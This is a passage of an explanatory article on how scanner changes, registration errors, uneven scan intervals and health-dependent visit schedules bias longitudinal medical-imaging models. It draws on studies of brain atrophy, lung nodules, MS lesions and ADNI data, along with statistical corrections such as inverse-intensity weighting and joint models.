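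The hypothetical patient in the first section changed scanners during the interval in which her hippocampus lost 270 mm³. At her earlier rate, it would have lost nearly 140 mm³. An offset between the scanners of about 130 mm³, or 3.7% of hippocampal volume, would therefore explain the whole apparent acceleration.

The same ambiguity affects a network that takes images directly as input. This formula does not describe such a network exactly, because a new scanner may not shift its output by a fixed amount. But if both scans in every training pair came from the same unchanged scanner, the network had no examples from which to learn to tell a shrinking brain from one whose edges look sharper on a newer scanner.

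### How large are the offsets?

In 2016, the University Hospital Basel replaced a 1.5-tesla Siemens scanner with a 3-tesla one. *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis* (Sinnecker, Schädelin et al., 2022) compared scans of 20 patients and 26 healthy controls from before and after the change, taken a median of 3.5 months apart. The study used SIENA, a program that aligns two scans and measures how far the edges of the brain have moved. The mean measured loss of brain volume was 4.1% in the patients and 3.4% in the controls.

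The controls appeared to lose 3.4% of their brain in 3.5 months, a rate of almost 12% a year. Healthy people do not lose brain tissue that fast, so nearly all of the apparent loss must come from the change of scanner. Over four years, the same offset would add 0.85% a year, which is harder to recognise as an error but still larger than the true rate in the example above.

Sinnecker and colleagues tried adjusting the images' brightness and filling in the patients' lesions before running SIENA, but neither helped. They then added the controls' average loss of 3.4% back to each patient's result, which left a loss of 0.7%. After this correction, the patients' brain loss across the scanner change no longer differed significantly from their loss at other times.

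The correction is much less reliable for a single patient. The controls' results had a standard deviation of 0.6%, equivalent to about 2% a year over such a short gap, although some of this spread is ordinary measurement noise. The controls were also much younger than the patients (mean age 31 versus 55), so it is unclear whether the remaining 0.7% reflects the disease or a larger scanner effect in older, more damaged brains. Sinnecker and colleagues warn that the correction applies only to this change of scanner, so each centre would need its own controls. Statistical methods such as longitudinal ComBat instead estimate scanner effects from the study's own repeated measurements.

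The upgrade also weakened the apparent relationship between brain loss and disability. When the team left out the interval containing the scanner change, each 1% of brain loss was associated with an extra 0.14 points on a ten-point disability scale. Including that interval without correction reduced the figure to 0.03, and correcting it raised the figure to 0.09. None of these relationships was statistically significant in such a small group, but one would expect this pattern if the offset were masking a real relationship. A model trained on uncorrected series could have the same problem.

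Offsets are usually smaller when the magnet strength stays the same. Medawar, Thieleking and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the effect of a scanner upgrade on measures of grey matter*, scanned 116 healthy adults on two successive versions of a 3-tesla Siemens scanner, the Verio and the newer Skyra, a median of 7.7 weeks apart. On average, the left hippocampus measured 2.2% larger on the Skyra and the right 1.7% larger. For someone whose hippocampus shrinks by 1% a year, moving from the Verio to the Skyra could hide around two years of shrinkage. The study compared two separate machines rather than one machine before and after an upgrade, so some of the difference may come from parts that an upgrade would leave in place.

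These scanners agreed very closely by the usual measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, which was 0.96 for the left hippocampus (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation is so high because people's hippocampi differ in size by far more than 2%. As in the OASIS comparison, this makes it a poor guide to how well change can be measured in one person.

The offset also varied across the brain. Cortex measured thicker on the Skyra than on the Verio in some frontal and central regions, and thinner towards the back and lower side of the brain. One correction factor for the whole brain would not remove this pattern, and a model that uses regional measurements could misclassify it as disease. Correcting the images for geometric distortion reduced the differences only slightly.

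Medawar and colleagues made these measurements because a large study in Leipzig, with two visits five to seven years apart, was deciding whether to upgrade its scanner. If everyone has the first scan on the old machine and the second on the new one, researchers can't separate the effects of ageing from those of the upgrade using the scans alone. ADNI's early participants also had to change scanners if they were still in the study when it moved everyone to 3 tesla.

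The offset is easier to estimate when only some participants change scanner. *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia* reports on an inherited disease that damages the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Cerebellar volume fell by an average of 0.7% a year between scans on the same machine, but appeared to grow by 1.3% a year when the scanner was upgraded from a Siemens Trio to a Prisma between scans. The researchers also scanned five volunteers before and after the upgrade and found most measurements stable, but they acknowledge that they could easily have missed a small difference with so few people.

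Some regional changes are larger still. *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade* studied the same type of upgrade in healthy volunteers under 50, with three to five months between scans. Volumes changed by up to 6.4% in regions of the cortex and 8.5% in deeper structures. The measured volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots often caused by disease of the small blood vessels, was 68% smaller after the upgrade. Healthy people of this age have few such spots, so a small absolute change can produce a large percentage. Most measurements were highly repeatable on each system, so good repeatability on one scanner does not guarantee that its measurements will match those from the next.

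A scanner change can affect even measurements of a tissue's physical properties, such as T1. *Rethinking MRI as a measurement device through modular and portable pipelines* (Karakuzu, Blostein and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that measured T1 can vary by as much as 30% after a scanner upgrade. Much of this variation comes from changes in the radio field that the scanner transmits, and manufacturers rarely disclose the relevant settings.

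### When two scans do not line up

Comparing scans usually requires software to align them. This step, called registration, can go wrong even when the scanner stays the same. *Unstable Prompts, Unreliable Segmentations* (Rocholl, Smit and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for ULS23, a model that outlines tumours on CT. The model is given a block of the scan and relies on the tumour being at its centre. For a follow-up scan, registration estimates where the centre of the old tumour should now be, and the model outlines what it finds in a block around that point. A simple rule then records the outlined object nearest the centre as the same tumour.

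The test used 300 CT scans of patients with metastatic melanoma, all from Siemens scanners at one hospital in Tübingen. Registration was often accurate, but it placed some tumours more than 10 mm from their true position. The model's outlines overlapped significantly less with the reference outlines at follow-up than at the first scan. The share of tumours the system missed or matched wrongly rose from 26.3% to 31.8%.

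That increase understates the problem, because in 31% of the follow-up cases the tumour had disappeared and the model correctly outlined nothing. Among the remaining cases, the error rate was about 46%. Rocholl and colleagues also made the task easier by using the true centre of the tumour whenever the dataset had no estimate from registration.

Registration is not the only possible cause of these errors, because tumours can also grow, shrink or merge between scans. To isolate the effect of registration, the team took the 30 tumours that the model had outlined best and moved the centre of the block away from each one in steps of 5 mm, up to 50 mm. The overlap between the model's outline and the reference stayed high up to about 20 mm, then fell almost to zero. Matching failed much sooner, dropping from correct for all 30 tumours with no displacement to fewer than half at 10 mm and almost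 none beyond 25 mm. At the largest displacements, the model usually outlined nothing.

ULS23 was trained on blocks with the target tumour in the middle, and its training data often left other tumours unmarked, so it learned to ignore objects near the edge. When registration places a tumour near the edge, the model does not outline it, and the matching rule either has nothing to match or selects a different object.

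The experiment clearly shows that displacement can cause both failures, but not that it caused most of the failures in the real follow-up scans. Shifts of up to 20 mm did not make the outlines fail, and many real registration errors were much smaller. Changes in the tumours may therefore explain a good part of the drop in outline quality. Matching is more sensitive to displacement, because it failed in the experiment at shifts of just over 10 mm, and registration errors of that size occurred in the real scans.

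If the system measures the wrong tumour, the growth rate is meaningless however long the gap between scans, whereas the error from a scanner offset shrinks when divided by a longer interval. A longer gap may make registration harder, since the patient's body has more time to change, although Rocholl and colleagues did not test this.

### Finding new lesions on an unfamiliar make of scanner

In multiple sclerosis, new lesions on a follow-up scan can lead a doctor to change a patient's treatment, so a false detection may affect care. MSSEG-2, a 2021 competition, tested how well software could find new lesions. The *Database description* from FLI-IAM, the French imaging network that hosted the competition, lists 100 patients with two brain MRI scans each, taken one to three years apart. The scans came from 15 scanners (six Philips, six Siemens and three GE). The organisers used 40 patients for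 training and 60 for testing, and excluded every GE image from the training set to see whether the programs would work on an unfamiliar make. This tested the programs on new scanners in general, and the description does not say how many patients changed scanner between their two scans.

Four neuroradiologists marked the new lesions, and a more senior colleague settled disagreements. Of the 60 test patients, 32 had new lesions, with an average of seven each. The table compares two of the experts with two of the programs, using figures from *New lesion segmentation for multiple sclerosis brain images* (Basaran, Matthews and Bai, 2022). The F1 score is based on lesions rather than patients, and all columns show averages per patient.

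| | F1 score | New lesions found | False lesions | False lesions in patients with no new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.709 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Expert 4 | 0.519 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Mediaire-B | 0.541 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 0.54 |
| LYLE | 0.443 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.04 |

Mediaire-B had the highest F1 score of the 29 entries. It found more new lesions than Expert 4 did, but marked over seven times as many false ones. LYLE raised few false alarms but missed about half of the new lesions. Commowick, Combès and colleagues (2023) also conclude in their summary of the competition, *Automatic methods for multiple sclerosis new lesions detection and segmentation*, that software can be more sensitive than experts but produces more false positives.

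The comparison favours the experts, because their own markings helped to define the correct answers. Hitziger, Ling and colleagues (2022), who developed Mediaire-B, therefore scored each expert against a reference built from the other three experts' markings (*Triplanar U-Net with lesion-wise voting for the segmentation of new lesions*). Mediaire-B then scored slightly higher than the experts' average. The experts also disagreed considerably with one another. When Kamraoui, Mansencal and colleagues (2022) scored Expert 1 against each of the others, the F1 score was only 0.49 to 0.56 (*Longitudinal detection of new MS lesions using deep learning*).

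Imperfect registration caused some of the programs' errors here too. Basaran and colleagues found that when an old lesion had grown and the two scans were slightly misaligned, their program could mark the lesion's enlarged edge as a new lesion. Aligning the scans more closely and cleaning up the images together raised the F1 score from 0.533 to 0.548, but neither step helped alone.

None of these four papers reports results for the GE scanners separately from the makes used in training, so the effect of excluding GE scanners from training remains unknown. FLI-IAM's *Challenge day* links to the scanner information and every program's results for each patient, so researchers could compare scores for GE patients with scores for the others. They would also need to check how well the experts did on the same patients, since a lower score on GE images might only mean that those patients had smaller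 or fainter lesions.

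## How do uneven intervals between scans mislead a model?

Even when the scanner stays the same, the images alone do not show whether a given amount of change took three months or three years. The gap between scans often has nothing to do with the patient's health. *ImageFlowNet* (2024) mentions the availability of doctors and imaging facilities and the patient's own preferences. It also lists doctors' assessments of the patient's condition, which are a separate problem because the timing of scans then carries information about the illness.

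The gaps between a patient's scans can range from days to years. In *MI-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray series, the median gap between a patient's first and second X-rays is 1.58 days, the mean is 48 days and the longest is 1,609 days. Gaps in outpatient imaging are less extreme but still irregular. The retinal images in *Diagnostic-Guided Longitudinal Modeling for Forecasting Retinal Atrophy Progression* (2026) come from routine care, with 2 to 10 visits per eye and a median gap of about six months.

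### The same growth at two different speeds

Suppose that a lung nodule grows from 100 to 125 mm³, an increase of 25%. Its diameter increases by only about 0.4 mm. If it grows exponentially, the time it takes to double in volume is

doubling time = Δt × ln 2 / ln(V₂/V₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the two volumes. If the scans are 90 days apart, the doubling time is about 280 days. If they are 365 days apart, it is about 1,134 days.

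A doctor would interpret these two results very differently. *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe* (Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues, 2025) cites a Korean study in which malignant solid nodules had a median doubling time of 248 days. The slower growth is more typical of subsolid nodules, which look hazy on CT and are usually less aggressive. *Dominant trajectory as a longitudinal framework for multiple ground-glass nodules* cites median doubling times of 759 to 1,832 days for three groups of growing subsolid nodules.

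The interval between scans can also affect the labels that a model learns from, because the same nodule can be labelled as growing after a long interval but not after a short one. *Clinical symptoms and prognosis of patients with pulmonary nodules* classes a nodule as growing only if its volume has increased by at least 25%, to avoid mistaking measurement noise for growth. With scans 90 days apart, this rule misses any nodule that takes longer than 280 days to double in volume. With scans a year apart, it detects nodules that take up to 1,134 days.

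### Counting visits instead of time

A plain recurrent network counts every gap as one step because it updates its summary of the patient, h, with the same function f at each visit:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the new scan and t is the visit number, not the date. Two patients with identical images therefore get identical predictions, even if one had scans three months apart and the other three years apart. A pairwise network that compares two scans without their dates has the same limitation.

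A model without scan dates can at best average over the intervals in its training data. Suppose 40% of nodules that grow by 25% in 90 days are cancerous, compared with 10% of those that take a year to grow that much. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the model should give them all a 25% risk of cancer. That estimate is far too low at a clinic that rescans everyone after 90 days. If all the training and test scans are a year apart, however, change is proportional to rate and the missing dates do no harm.

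Gao, Huo and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem with artificial data in *Distanced LSTM*. They drew white blobs on small photographs to represent nodules at five time points, and made the malignant ones grow three times as fast as the benign ones. In one version they matched the sizes of malignant and benign nodules, so that only the intervals differed. An ordinary image network and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, both had an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. A modified LSTM that also received the times had an AUC of 0.995. The images were designed to contain no useful information without the times, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how large it is in patients.

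The differences are smaller on real scans. *ViSTA* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) predicted whether early lung cancers were invasive from CT series spanning 30 to 2,813 days. Its time-aware model had an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.783 for an LSTM that treated all gaps as equal. However, the test set had only 69 nodules, and the two models differed in more than their use of time. Doubling time alone had an AUC of 0.606, so even the correct growth rate predicted invasiveness much less well than the models that used the images.

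Testing the same model with and without scan times is a cleaner comparison. In *STRIDE*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2026) classified pairs of MRI scans from 98 patients treated for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Adding the interval between scans to their basic model raised the average AUC from 0.678 to 0.699, a small gain given that even the finished model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.083 between test groups. In *Multi-scale Spatio-temporal Transformer-based Imbalanced Longitudinal Learning for Glaucoma Forecasting*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) switched off the part of their network that weights past eye images by their distance in time. The AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961, but only seven of the 70 test series included a change from healthy to glaucoma.

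Using the real scan dates sometimes makes no difference to a model's accuracy. In *Conditional Neural ODE for Longitudinal Parkinson's Disease Progression Forecasting*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used MRI scans taken 0.61 to 2.27 years apart, with an average gap of 1.11 years. For models that expect regular visits, they set the interval to one year. The best of these models had a mean squared error of 0.0281, compared with 0.0283 for a standard continuous-time model that can use the real dates. Their own model, which also estimates each patient's disease stage and speed of progression, had an error of 0.0258.

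### Short gaps are noisy and long gaps hide changes of direction

Giving a model the dates does not make every rate reliable. Suppose that each volume measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors at the two visits are independent. Their variances add, so the difference between the volumes has a standard deviation of √2σ. Dividing by the interval gives

error in the yearly rate = √2σ/Δt

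For example, if a hippocampal measurement has an error of 1%, the yearly rate has an error of 5.7 percentage points when the scans are three months apart, 1.4 points after one year and 0.5 points after three years. A true loss of 1% a year cannot be detected in a single three-month comparison. This random error in the rate shrinks as the interval grows, as does the error from a change of scanner.

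Smith, Rahman and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of Volumetric Computed Tomography of Stable Small Pulmonary Nodules*, measured the noise in volume measurements of 89 nodules that had stayed stable for over two years. The standard deviation of the measured volume was 5.7% of the nodule's size. By their formula, if scans were 30 days apart, about 26% of stable nodules would appear to be growing fast enough to double in under 400 days, a common sign of cancer. With scans 81 days apart, fewer than 5% would.

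The team then compared every possible pair of scans of each nodule, such as the first with the second and the first with the fourth. This varied the interval while keeping the patients the same. Nine of 579 comparisons falsely suggested cancer, and all nine involved scans no more than 100 days apart. The true rate is probably higher, because the team had excluded nodules whose measured volume varied by more than 25%, which removed some of the noisiest measurements.

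The European Society of Thoracic Imaging (ESTI) allows for this noise in its screening rules, as Prokop and colleagues explain. ESTI assumes that 95% of repeat measurements of an unchanged nodule differ by less than 15%. An earlier European rule called for further tests whenever the doubling time was under 600 days, whatever the interval, but ESTI uses a stricter threshold for shorter intervals. The table shows how much a nodule must grow to reach each threshold.

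| Time between scans | Growth needed under the 600-day rule | ESTI threshold | Growth needed under ESTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 11% | 250 days | 28% |
| 180 days | 23% | 400 days | 37% |
| 365 days | 52% | 500 days | 66% |

At 90 days, the old rule requires only 11% growth, which measurement noise alone would produce in around 8% of unchanged nodules. A model that converts volumes to growth rates and applies one cut-off regardless of the interval would have the same problem.

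Longer intervals reduce the noise but can hide changes in the direction or rate of growth or loss. If a tumour halves in size after treatment and then returns to its original size within a year, scans taken before treatment and a year later show no change. The hypothetical patient in the first section may have lost her 270 mm³ of hippocampus steadily over the three-year gap, or lost 45 mm³ a year for two years and then about 180 mm³ in the third. Waiting also gives disease time to progress. Prokop and colleagues calculate that a nodule 5.8 mm across would reach 2 cm within a year if its volume doubled every 68 days.

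### Training on one interval and testing on another

A model trained on yearly scans learns how much growth is dangerous over a year. A nodule that doubles every 250 days grows by 175% in that time, and one that doubles every 600 days grows by 52%. But scans of the faster nodule taken 90 days apart show growth of only 28%, so the model may rank this nodule as safer than the slower one.

Gao and colleagues tested a change of this kind on chest CT. They trained models on two scans per person from the National Lung Screening Trial, where scans were a year apart, and tested them on irregularly timed clinical scans from their own institution. All the models used image features from the same network. The table shows the models' AUCs in cross-validation within the trial and on the clinical scans.

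| Model | Yearly trial scans | Irregular clinical scans |
|---|---|---|
| Latest scan only | 0.742 | 0.851 |
| Two scans combined, no times | 0.780 | 0.765 |
| LSTM, no times | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| tLSTM, with times | 0.808 | 0.887 |
| DLSTM, with times | 0.826 | 0.891 |

The clinical scans were easier to classify overall, so the models are best compared within each column. On the yearly scans, adding an earlier scan always helped, and the LSTM did as well as the tLSTM. On the irregular scans, the two models that used an earlier scan without its date did worse than the model that ignored it. The LSTM also scored 0.049 lower than the tLSTM. One would expect these results if uneven timing made the earlier scan misleading.

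However, the hospital and patients changed along with the schedule. The clinical data also combined two groups, one in which 69% of people had cancer and another in which 2% did. If the groups had different follow-up intervals, a model whose output varied with the interval could have separated them partly because of that difference.

A cleaner experiment would keep the patients, final scan and outcome the same and change only the date of the earlier scan. ADNI participants with scans at 0, 12 and 24 months would be suitable, since a model could compare the final scan with either of the earlier ones. Such experiments seem to be very rare for deep-learning models that take images as input. Most of the controlled evidence comes from experiments that remove visits, and from models that use measurements such as brain volumes.

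### Fewer visits than in training

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Alzheimer's disease progression using deep recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network on ADNI data and then gave it data from one, two, three or four visits by the same test participants. The mAUC for diagnosis was 0.911 with four visits, 0.908 with two and 0.897 with one. The error in predicted volume of the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that enlarge as the brain shrinks, was 29% higher with one visit than with four. None of these differences was statistically significant.

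This robustness may not carry over to models that rely on images. The network received 23 variables, including cognitive test scores and the current diagnosis. In a separate test with all available visits, hiding the diagnosis reduced the mAUC from 0.944 to 0.878, while hiding hippocampal volume reduced it only to 0.941. A single visit supplies the diagnosis, so the network needed less history.

*Dementia-R1* (2026) found a much larger loss with a language model that predicts dementia from clinical data. In 342 ADNI participants with at least four visits, keeping only a quarter of the measurement dates reduced the AUC from 0.887 to 0.768. The loss was smaller in two hospital datasets. *Dementia-R1* attributes the difference to ADNI's lack of written clinical notes, which made the model rely more on the measurements.

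Removing visits can also unintentionally change the prediction horizon. A model that predicts a patient's fifth scan from the first two instead of the first four has less history and must predict further ahead. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) therefore varies the number of past scans separately from the number of visits between the last scan and the target. It still measures the horizon in visits, which are not equally spaced, so the same horizon can cover different lengths of time for different patients.

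### Predicting further ahead

As with the breast cancer models, predictions for dementia become less accurate further ahead. For the network built by Nguyen and colleagues, balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, fell from 0.935 in the first year to 0.810 in the sixth. The network's error for ventricular volume rose almost fivefold. Assuming that nothing would change worked nearly as well in the first year but much worse after that.

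Some models have no fixed prediction horizon. The glaucoma model of Yang and colleagues predicts the diagnosis at the next visit, whenever that is. If a new clinic sees patients half as often, the model has to predict twice as far ahead. *Diagnostic-Guided Longitudinal Modeling for Forecasting Retinal Atrophy Progression* avoids this ambiguity by specifying a target date.

### Filling in missing visits

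One way to use an ordinary recurrent network on irregular data is to divide time into equal steps, such as six months, and assign each visit to the nearest step. The number of steps between visits then approximates the time between them, but many steps are empty, and most networks need a value for every step.

Suppose someone's hippocampus measures 3,600 mm³ at the start and 3,492 mm³ three years later, with no scans in between. Carrying the last value forward shows no change for two years, then a sudden 3% drop. Linear interpolation gives a steady loss of 36 mm³ a year, which is more plausible but hides any change of direction between the scans. It also requires the later scan, which a clinic does not yet have when it makes a prediction.

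*Training recurrent neural networks robust to incomplete data* (Mehdipour Ghazi, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of handling gaps in MRI volumes from 742 ADNI participants. One LSTM had each gap filled with the last available value, and another had each gap filled with an average. A third, "robust" LSTM had missing inputs set to zero and was trained so that missing values did not count as errors. The table shows the mean absolute error for ventricular volume as a fraction of the space inside the skull.

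| Method | Yearly steps | Half-yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.00472 | 0.01030 |
| Average value | 0.00620 | 0.00973 |
| Robust LSTM | 0.00307 | 0.00272 |

The half-yearly version included extra scans from months 6 and 18, yet the error more than doubled when the team filled gaps by carrying earlier values forward. The extra time steps increased the share of missing values from 63% to 78%. The network was also trained to reproduce the filled-in values as if they were real, so it probably learned to predict no change too often. The robust LSTM, however, benefited from the extra scans.

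Mehdipour Ghazi and colleagues also randomly removed up to half of the measurements from the yearly training data. The robust LSTM remained the most accurate until about 74% of all values were missing, after which carrying values forward worked best. Real gaps are often less random, so this limit may not apply in a clinic.

Nguyen and colleagues tried another approach, in which the network fills each gap with its own prediction.

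| Method | mAUC for diagnosis | Error in ventricular volume |
|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.923 | 0.00247 |
| Linear interpolation | 0.910 | 0.00193 |
| Network's own prediction | 0.944 | 0.00156 |

Interpolating missing values led to better predictions of ventricular volume than carrying values forward, but slightly worse predictions of diagnosis. The results may be mixed because interpolation leaks the answer during training. With monthly steps, an interpolated value for month 11 is almost the same as the real value for month 12, which the network is supposed to predict. The network can do well in training by copying the month 11 value, but for a real patient that value can't be interpolated because the next scan has not happened yet.

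Step length mattered much less than the method of filling the steps. When the network filled the gaps itself, its mAUC was 0.944 with one-month steps, 0.942 with three-month steps and 0.940 with six-month steps. Rounding a visit date by up to three months therefore did little harm in ADNI, where the disease progresses over years. The same rounding would matter far more for a lung nodule that doubles in 90 days.

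## What if sicker patients are scanned more often?

The gaps between scans discussed so far have mostly been accidents of scheduling, but visits can also be informative, meaning that their timing depends on the patient's health. A doctor who sees a suspicious nodule may ask the patient to return in three months instead of twelve, and a patient who feels worse may come in early. Informative visits cause two problems. Sick patients contribute more scans than healthy ones, so an average over scans gives them more weight, and a model can use the scan dates as a clue to who is sick.

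Researchers seldom report enough to check for this. *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of studies with irregularly timed health data. In 86% of those studies, readers could not tell whether the visits were informative.

### What drives the visit rate

Statisticians describe the timing of visits with a visit rate, which is how often a patient is likely to come at a given moment. A common form is

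r(t) = r₀(t) × exp(βw + u)

where t is the time since the last visit and r₀(t) is a baseline rate that all patients share. The term w stands for recorded information, such as the last diagnosis, and β for its effect. If w is 1 for patients with impairment and 0 for others, a β of 0.7 means that impairment doubles the rate. The term u covers whatever else makes a patient come more or less often, such as symptoms that nobody wrote down.

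The three terms for missing data also apply to visits. Visits are "at random" if their timing depends on the disease only through recorded information. Gasparini and colleagues give the example of a doctor who monitors a patient more closely after an abnormal result. Visits are "not at random" if their timing still depends on the patient's current health after accounting for all recorded information. This can happen when patients choose to come in because they feel unwell, or skip an appointment because the treatment does not seem to help.

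Analysts can correct for recorded reasons for a visit much more easily than for unrecorded ones. But *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* (2023) points out that the data cannot show which kind of reason led to the visits. Checking would require knowing how ill patients were when nobody examined them.

### Two centres with different recall policies

Suppose two centres each follow 1,000 patients with lung nodules. Their scanners and patients are alike, and 5.6% of the patients at each centre have cancer. Centre A recalls patients at three months if its doctors are worried about them and at twelve months otherwise. Centre B recalls everyone at three months.

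| Centre | Return visit | Patients | With cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| A | 12 months | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| B | 3 months | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

A model trained at centre A can learn that a short interval means a 20% risk and a long one a 2% risk. It would have an AUC of 0.77 there from the interval alone. At centre B, it would give every patient a 20% risk, so its AUC would be 0.5 and it would predict 200 cancers instead of 56.

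A model that also uses the images would fail less obviously. At centre A, a three-month return multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.2. If the model treats this as separate evidence from the images, a patient at centre B with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 32%. The AUC at centre B would not reveal this error, because the model multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

The opposite error, underestimating risk, is more dangerous. A model using the interval alone would predict 20 cancers among 1,000 patients at a centre that recalls everyone at twelve months, when there are 56.

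How much the interval helps a model depends on why centre A recalls patients early. If it recalls everyone whose nodule exceeds a certain size, the scan already shows the reason, and a model that measures size well gains nothing from the interval. The model may still rely on the interval if that is easier to learn, much as the pneumonia models relied on the hospital. If the doctors act on something that is in neither the images nor the records, the model can only pick it up from the interval.

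### ADNI's visit schedule as a clue to diagnosis

ADNI contains a real example. *Alzheimer's Disease Progression Prediction Based on Manifold Mapping* (Hong, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists its ADNI records by diagnosis and month of visit.

| Diagnosis | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 401 | 9 | 348 |
| Mild impairment | 699 | 639 | 196 | 432 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 281 | 332 | 82 | 285 |
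| Share normal | 28% | 29% | 3% | 33% |

A model that called every month-18 record impaired would be right 97% of the time. The reason is in the protocol for the study's first phase, in which ADNI (2005) planned these visits:

| Group at enrolment | Planned visits (months) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0, 6, 12, 24, 36 |
| Mild impairment | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 36 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0, 6, 12, 24 |

Only people who enrolled with mild impairment were due for a visit at month 18, so the 82 Alzheimer's records from that month probably belong to people who developed dementia after enrolling. The labels seem to reflect the diagnosis at each visit, because the number of Alzheimer's records rises from 248 at the start to 332 at month 12.

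As in ADNI's current phase, the dates therefore reveal a participant's group. Leaving them out would not fully prevent this, because the number of planned visits also differs (four for Alzheimer's disease, five for normal participants and six for mild impairment). Missed appointments make this pattern less clear but do not remove it. The schedule helps much less in predicting which people with mild impairment will develop dementia, because they all had the same planned visit times. A high score for telling the three diagnoses apart is therefore more suspect than a high score for predicting dementia within the impaired group.

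The clue also changes within ADNI. In the next phase, ADNI replaced the month-18 visit with a telephone call for people with early mild impairment, and in the phase after that it did the same for new participants (ADNI, 2010). From May 2014, people who had enrolled with mild impairment came to the clinic every year. Those who had enrolled as normal came every two years, or every year if they had become impaired, so a switch from two-year to one-year gaps was a sign of decline. MRI scans remained two years apart for all of these groups, so this newer clue is in the clinic dates and not the scan dates.

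### Weighting each scan by the visit rate

Inverse-intensity weighting corrects for some patients being scanned more often than others. Suppose a study has 100 stable patients, who lose 1% of their hippocampus and have one scan each year, and 100 declining patients, who lose 3% and have four scans. The true average loss is 2% a year, but averaging over all 500 scans gives 2.6%, because 400 of them come from the declining patients. Giving each of those 400 scans a quarter as much weight as a stable patient's scan brings the average back to 2%.

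The analyst estimates the visit rate from the records, then weights each measurement by 1/exp(βw). The rate can depend on past measurements and on factors that affect only attendance, according to *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2024). Distance from the hospital might be one such factor. Developers could apply the same weights to a network's training errors so that frequently scanned patients do not dominate what it learns.

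The method assumes that visits are at random, that the model of the visit rate is correct, and that every kind of patient has some chance of a visit. ADNI's first phase breaks the last assumption because people who enrolled as normal were not due for a scan at month 18, so no weight can recover their brain volumes at that point.

Better records make the first assumption more plausible. *Why recommended visit intervals should be extracted when conducting longitudinal analyses* (2024) builds the weights from the return date the doctor recommended at the previous visit. That date may reflect concerns the doctor did not otherwise write down. The date does not explain why a patient came back earlier than recommended, so the paper also tests how much the results would change if visits were not at random. Another extension, *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly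 measured longitudinal data* (2025), allows for patients who stop coming altogether because of their health.

### Modelling visits and disease together

A joint model can allow for unrecorded reasons, at the price of stronger assumptions. It fits one equation for the visit rate and another for the measurement, and the hidden term u appears in both. In the version that Gasparini and colleagues use, the measurement is

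y = αz + γu + v + ε

where z is recorded information with effect α, v is the patient's own usual level and ε is random error. The number γ links the two equations. If a patient comes more often than the records would predict, the model infers a high u, and γ determines how far this shifts the expected measurement. If γ is zero, visit frequency carries no extra information about the measurement.

Gasparini and colleagues tested this model on simulated data, with 1,000 datasets of 200 people for each scenario. When the hidden term affected both visits and measurements, the joint model estimated the effect of a treatment with little or no bias. An ordinary mixed model, which gives each person their own baseline but ignores the timing of visits, underestimated the effect. Inverse-intensity weighting was also biased, as expected, since its weights cannot include the hidden term. The worst method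 was to adjust for each person's total number of visits, which depends partly on what happens after a given measurement.

This test favours the joint model because the data were generated from that model's own equations. The model assumes u is constant for each patient and follows a bell curve across patients, but a real patient may start coming more often only after getting worse. Adding a planned yearly visit for everyone also removed the ordinary model's bias, so a study that can schedule some scans regardless of health may not need the more complicated joint model.

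In records of 36,527 people with chronic kidney disease, the joint model's γ was negative, meaning that patients who came unusually often had worse kidney function. The joint and ordinary models still gave similar estimates of how kidney function changed over time. But the weighted model estimated a difference between men and women about seven times as large as the others did, although Gasparini and colleagues doubt that this matters clinically. The true values are unknown for real patients, so the disagreement does not show which method is wrong.

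### Hidden states in mammographic density

A latent Markov model describes disease as a series of hidden states, such as low and high risk. Each month, a patient stays in one state or moves to another with some probability, and each state makes certain measurements more likely. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and on recorded characteristics, and that a measurement depends only on the state at that moment. The basic model treats a month without a visit as missing data. It can be extended to account for informative visits by letting the chance of a visit depend on the hidden state. For example, if high-risk patients are three times as likely to come in a given month, a visit triples the odds that the patient is in the high-risk state, before anyone looks at the scan.

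Danisman, Oflaz and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling risk and masking in mammographic density under irregular follow-up*, used the basic form to study 616 overweight or obese women at a hospital in Ankara, 40% of whom had breast cancer. Dense breast tissue is associated with a higher risk of cancer and also hides tumours on a mammogram (masking). The researchers tried to separate these two effects using radiologists' density grades, from B (less dense) to D (most dense), at five visits per woman.

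The team placed the visits on a grid of 80 months, leaving 75 of each woman's 80 values to fill in. Density normally falls with age, and only two of 2,464 changes between visits were increases. If two neighbouring visits had the same grade, the team therefore gave that grade to every month between them. If the grades differed, it drew the month of the change at random from a fitted model, and it repeated the whole process three times. The team also had to fill in some months before a woman's first visit or after her last. It reports extrapolating by less than a year, but five visits 14 months apart span only about 56 months, leaving around two years to fill.

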